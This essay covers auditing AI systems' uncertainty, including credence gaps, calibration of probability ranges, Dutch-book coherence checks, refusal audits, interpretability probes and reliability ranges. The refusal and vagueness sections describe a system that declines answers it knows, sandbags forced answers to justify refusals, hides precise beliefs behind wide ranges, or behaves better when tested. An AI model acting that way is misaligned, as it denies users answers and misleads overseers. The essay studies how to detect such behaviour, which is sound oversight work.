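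Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject the argument that a model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they came to track the truth as a means to that end. Herrmann and Levinstein would count something inside a model as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards:

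- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on matters where the model should know the truth.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and probability, and does not change when someone rephrases the sentence.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

Accuracy and coherence alone do not show that a model represents the truth. For example, a model that instead represented what most Westerners believe could meet both standards on a typical set of test sentences.

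Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, partly because models at the time did little except produce text. On one philosophical view, though, a system has beliefs if treating it as rational predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder later tested models by that standard, and the most capable ones did well. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026), by contrast, holds that a language model's credences belong to phrasings rather than to the claims those phrasings express. It accepts that a model whose credences stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation would help to refute this.

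Overseers can test most of these standards separately, so they don't have to wait for philosophers to agree. But the results depend on how they measure the model's confidence. Keeling and Street point out that a model can answer "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the probability of "Yes" alone understates its confidence. Adding the probabilities of the synonyms helps, but nobody knows how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

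### A credence gap or a noisy number

An auditor can look for a credence gap by offering a system a choice between two tickets with the same prize. One pays if the new component fails, and the other is a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. The auditor raises that chance until the system switches to the lottery ticket, then repeats the test, replacing the first ticket with one that pays if the component survives.

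| The system's state and rule | Switching point, failure | Switching point, survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact credence of 20% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Exact credence of 20%, noisy choices | Around 20% | Around 80% | About 100% |
| Range of 10% to 30%, worst-case rule | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| Range of 10% to 30%, permissive rule | Anywhere from 10% to 30% | Anywhere from 70% to 90% | Not fixed |

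Under the worst-case rule, the total falls short of 100% by the width of the range. Equal prizes prevent the system's attitude to larger and smaller sums from affecting the result. However, a system with an exact credence could also produce a total of 80% if it dislikes unknown chances. The test would then show that its stated 20% does not predict its choices, but would not show that it has a gap.

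Noisy choices and a permissive rule are harder to tell apart. The auditor can measure the noise by offering the system two lotteries with known chances, say 20% and 22%. If the system nearly always picks the better lottery but chooses erratically about the component, random error in choosing probably isn't the reason. The system's credence might still vary between conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. An auditor should therefore also repeat the choice several times after the same piece of reasoning.

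Smolin and Wilder did not set out to test for gaps, but their results are relevant. Their predictions hardly changed when they inferred two numbers per case instead of one. If the models had held ranges whose widths varied and affected their choices, the second number should have improved the predictions.

They also presented equivalent decisions in different ways. With a single probability of failure, a bet that wins four points if the component fails and loses one if it survives is worth taking when that probability is above 20%. Inspecting the component is worthwhile above the same threshold if a missed failure is four times as bad as a false alarm. With a range of 10% to 30%, the worst-case rule rejects the bet but recommends the inspection. The strongest models treated such pairs of decisions similarly, which is evidence that they weren't combining wide ranges with that rule in these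 tasks.

### Checking reports against outcomes

An auditor needs many resolved cases to check whether point probabilities are calibrated, so this test can't be used on a one-off disaster. It takes roughly 500 cases to detect reliably that events reported at 20% happen 25% of the time. Rare events require many more, and it takes about 10,000 cases to detect that events reported at 0.1% happen 0.2% of the time.

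To check a range, the auditor asks whether any probability in it is compatible with the observed frequency. Suppose a system reports "10% to 30%" for each of 100 components, all of different types, and their failures are independent. If every report is right, the expected number of failures is between 10 and 30, but the actual number can fall outside those limits by chance. In the table, a report counts as refuted if a count at least as extreme as the one observed would have less than a 2.5% chance, even under the most favourable probability in the range.

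| Failures among 100 components | Report of 20% | Report of 10% to 30% | Report of 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Refuted | Refuted | Passes |
| 8 | Refuted | Passes | Passes |
| 20 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 35 | Refuted | Passes | Passes |
| 45 | Refuted | Refuted | Passes |

If the event occurs in anywhere from 5 to 39 of 100 cases, the result is consistent with the range of 10% to 30%, so 100 cases reveal only large errors. If the true rate were 35%, the test would detect the error about one time in six. With 1,000 cases, it would detect the error more than nine times in ten.

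The components need to come from different types because those of one type share an unknown failure rate. An engineer who has seen one failure in eight trials can give the next component a 10% to 30% chance of failing without claiming that the type's failure rate lies in that range. If the rate turns out to be 40%, about 40 of the next 100 components of that type will fail, but all those failures reflect a single piece of bad luck for the engineer.

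An average can also hide errors that cancel out. If half the components come from a production line with no failures and half from a line with a 40% failure rate, the overall rate is 20% and the range passes. The auditor should test each line separately. If each component has at least a 10% chance of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 components is at most about one in 200.

A range from 0 to 1 passes whatever happens, and in Manchingal and colleagues' check, many ranges passed easily because they were wide. Auditors therefore also have to judge how wide the ranges are. Since no single score can reward honesty about both exact credences and ranges, auditors should publish the pass rate and the average width together.

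Auditors can test whether a system's range narrows as the evidence increases. They could give it invented test records with 1 failure in 8 components, 10 in 80 and 100 in 800, each in a separate conversation. Under Walley's model with *s* = 2, the width of the range should fall from 20 percentage points to about 2.4 and then 0.25. Another method could reasonably give different figures, but a system whose range stayed equally wide would not be responding to the amount of evidence. Auditors can run this test without known outcomes, although a system might handle simple invented records better than the messier evidence it meets in use.

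### Checks that need no outcomes

Overseers can also test coherence before anyone knows the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Nobody knows, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 100%.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses three checks on exact probabilities. An event should get the same probability however the question describes it, a broader event should never get a lower probability than a narrower one, and the probabilities of an event and its complement should add up to 1. The checks also apply to ranges. For example, "fails within a month" is narrower than "fails within a year", so neither end of its range should be higher than the corresponding end of the range for a year.

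*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how incoherent a set of probabilities is by calculating the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against it, as a share of the total stake. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one band, 38.33% for the next band, and 81.67% for the two combined, although the separate figures add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bought a ticket paying $1 on each separate band and sold one on the combination would gain 3.3 cents whatever happened, or about 1.1% of the total stake.

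In a test of 15 models on questions about 100 combinations of stock and date, the average guaranteed profit ran from 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied much less, with average Brier penalties between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The method also works for distant events. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead allowed profits of 0.7% to 0.8%.

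Random noise explains little of this, because GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers to 95% of questions in all five repeats. Irrelevant remarks, including a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning, made its answers less coherent. This supports the view that a model's probabilities depend partly on wording. But when the researchers asked all 14 questions about a stock at once, the incoherence almost disappeared. An auditor should therefore ask related questions in separate conversations, since a system given them together can make its answers agree.

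A system whose ranges fail the basic test can also be made to lose money on bets whatever happens. The test requires the lower probabilities of competing answers to total at most 100% and the upper ones at least 100%. Suppose a system gives 5% to 10% for a crack, 5% to 15% for a burnout and 60% to 70% for survival, so the upper probabilities total only 95%. If it sells $1 tickets at those upper probabilities, a buyer can get all three for 95 cents and collect $1 from whichever one wins.

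A stricter test is to check, for each end of each range, whether some distribution that fits all the ranges reaches it. Ranges of 10% to 30% for failure and 60% to 90% for survival pass the basic test but fail this one. If failure is at most 30%, survival must be at least 70%, so the system has not used its failure range to narrow its survival range.

Andrews and Sarkar's measure extends naturally to ranges, where it is the smallest amount by which every range must widen for a single probability distribution to fit inside them all. In the stock example, that is 1.1 percentage points on each side. A system can therefore pass this check by reporting wider ranges. Coherence doesn't imply accuracy for exact numbers either, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow is coherent.

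Belief functions give an auditor more to inspect. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) treats a wide credal set as a sign of limited or conflicting evidence, but the width alone doesn't show which. Undivided mass points to limited evidence. Conflicting mass, measured before the combination rule discards or moves it, points to disagreement between sources. The auditor should therefore ask for each source's masses as well as the final result. A list of sources would also show whether two reports rest on the same eight trials. Masses from an evidential neural network need a further check because they can reflect a training setting rather than the amount of data. The auditor can ask the developer to retrain the network on fewer cases and see whether its undivided mass grows.

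### Auditing refusals

A system's overall error rate is little evidence of whether it declines the right questions. An auditor needs to know the share of questions it answers for each topic and each group of users, and should make it answer a random sample of the questions it declined.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Error rate among answers | 5% | 5% |
| Right answers in 50 forced replies | 20 | 47 |

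The error rates are the same, so an audit of the answers alone would find no problem. Under Chow's rule, the system should answer when it is at least 90% likely to be right. Its refusals in Region A seem sensible on average, but in Region B it withholds answers that are right about 94% of the time.

A system that wanted to justify its refusals could deliberately answer badly when forced to answer. To check for this, the auditor can include questions that the system has answered correctly in other conversations. If it often gets them wrong when forced to answer after a refusal, its forced answers are not a fair measure of what it knows. The auditor should also record the system's stated reason for each refusal, since a confidentiality rule can justify withholding a correct answer.

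### When vagueness conceals a belief

A single outcome cannot refute a range such as "10% to 30%", so a system or its developer could use one to avoid blame. The system might have a precise estimate but report only a range that contains it. The report would not be false, but it would withhold the more precise estimate from the user.

A system's choices can show that it has information its reported ranges leave out. Suppose a system reports a 10% to 30% chance of a fault for each of 400 components and recommends inspecting 100 of them. Inspectors find faults in 30 of those 100, and in 10 of another 100 chosen at random from the rest. Both rates fit the reported range, but the recommendations separated riskier components from safer ones even though the system gave every component the same range.

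Yamin and colleagues ran a similar test on exact probabilities, counting deferring as an action. They found such omissions in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset, even after recalibrating the probabilities. However, passing the test would not prove honesty, because a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport its belief and then act consistently with the false report. Overseers also need to test whether probabilities are coherent, because models that did well when their reports were compared with their choices did not necessarily give coherent probabilities.

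Overseers can also check a range by asking the same question again in fresh conversations. If a system reports a range of 10% to 30% but gives single numbers above 30% a fifth of the time, the range is too narrow to describe its uncertainty. Answers that stay within the range are weaker evidence that the range is right, since a system can default to the same answer every time.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) reports on a larger exercise of this kind. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff then assessed repeated answers to 22 of the questions on criteria that included consistency and whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty. Many answers were reliable, but staff found a handful of clear failures of consistency. In one, a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

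Full Fact also marked chatbots down for out-of-date answers. An answer should change when a policy changes, so an auditor who only counted changes would penalise a system for correctly updating its answers. Full Fact avoided this problem by comparing the answers with its own benchmark answers.

Companies can also use unwarranted uncertainty as a pretext to deny people service. An independent auditor can detect this by testing the system on reference cases, whose right answers the auditor already knows. If the system reports a 50% to 60% chance of being right about one group's cases but gets 95 out of 100 of that group's reference cases right, its uncertainty is either faked or badly calibrated, and neither justifies the refusals. A range as wide as 0% to 100% would pass this test because it includes every possible result. To catch such ranges, the auditor can use pairs of cases that differ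 only in the person's group, since the same evidence should produce ranges of the same width. The company should not know which cases are in the reference set, and the auditor needs to confirm that the tested system is the one customers use.

### Signals inside the model

Overseers with access to a model's internal activity can look for uncertainty that its reports leave out. One common tool is a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict from this activity whether a sentence is true. Early results looked good, but Herrmann and Levinstein then tested probes on sentences with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, one method's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some negated sentences. The probes had learned something that matched truth in the original sentences but not in the new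 ones.

A probe with only two labels must classify every sentence as true or false, so it cannot detect a credence gap. Adding a "neither true nor false" label lets the probe mark sentences that the model does not class as either. But that label could cover both "this fair coin will land heads", where 50% is exactly right, and a claim the model has no information about, so a high score on it would not show a credence gap.

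In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) looked for signals that a sentence is ambiguous rather than false. They paired ambiguous sentences with clear rewrites, then subtracted the model's average internal activity on the clear sentences from its average on the ambiguous ones. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. They found separate directions for four kinds of ambiguity, including words with several meanings and unclear grammar, in seven openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters.

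Adding such a direction to a model's activity made it more likely to label a sentence ambiguous. In the layers the researchers selected, the effect was weak but larger for sentences that were ambiguous. The signal can also be misleading. The model at first labeled a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born as clear, but with the direction added, it described the phrasing as something that could be slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title.

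Adding the directions during use improved calibration only sporadically. Nikas and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning the models while discouraging changes to their activity outside these directions. This reduced overconfidence with little or no effect on accuracy. But it may create a problem for auditors, because if developers train a model's confidence through the same directions that an auditor reads, agreement between that confidence and the auditor's reading is no longer independent evidence that the confidence is honest.

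Ambiguity in a question is also different from thin evidence. The same method could look for a signal of thin evidence by pairing descriptions of the factory's two component types. Both would have a 20% chance of failure, but one estimate would be based on eight trials and the other on a thousand. A direction that separated such pairs across many subjects would show that the model represents how much evidence it has. To show that this signal affects the model's behavior, the researchers would also have to alter it and see whether the model's choices changed.

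### Ranges for the overseer's own beliefs

Overseers who have run only a limited number of tests can estimate a model's reliability as a range. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this, HIP-LLM, in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define reliability as the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure. Because experts disagree about what to assume before testing, the method starts from a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution.

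Under Walley's simpler model with *s* = 2, an AI system that completes 1,000 test tasks without a failure has between a 0% and 0.2% chance of failing the next one. That range is narrow, but the range for the chance of at least one failure widens as the overseer considers more future tasks.

| Future tasks | Chance of no failure, Laplace's assumption | Chance of no failure, Walley's range |
|---|---|---|
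| 100 | 91% | 83% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 25% to 100% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 1% to 100% |

An overseer who has experience with similar models can narrow the range by ruling out some starting assumptions. If that experience limits the starting probability of failure to between 10% and 50%, the range for the next 1,000 tasks becomes 50% to 87%. HIP-LLM allows for this kind of prior knowledge, and the overseer can publish the assumptions so that others can dispute them.

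The method also accounts for how people will use the model. If the model fails 9 of 900 coding tasks and 10 of 100 legal ones, its failure rate over the whole test is 1.9%, but for a firm whose tasks are half coding and half legal, the rate is 5.5%. Applying Walley's model to each field separately gives the firm a range of about 5.4% to 6.5%. HIP-LLM also shares results between related areas, so a model's record in Python affects the estimate for C++, but its record in coding does not affect the estimate for law.

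The calculation's main limitation is its assumption that each task starts in a fresh session and that the tasks are independent draws from normal use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state that long conversations and agents with memory or tools break this assumption, because one mistake can affect later steps. The calculation would also overstate how well a model behaves in use if the model behaved better in tests. The ranges reflect only uncertainty about the starting assumptions and uncertainty from the limited number of tests, so an overseer who suspects either problem should not treat even the lower end as a guaranteed minimum.
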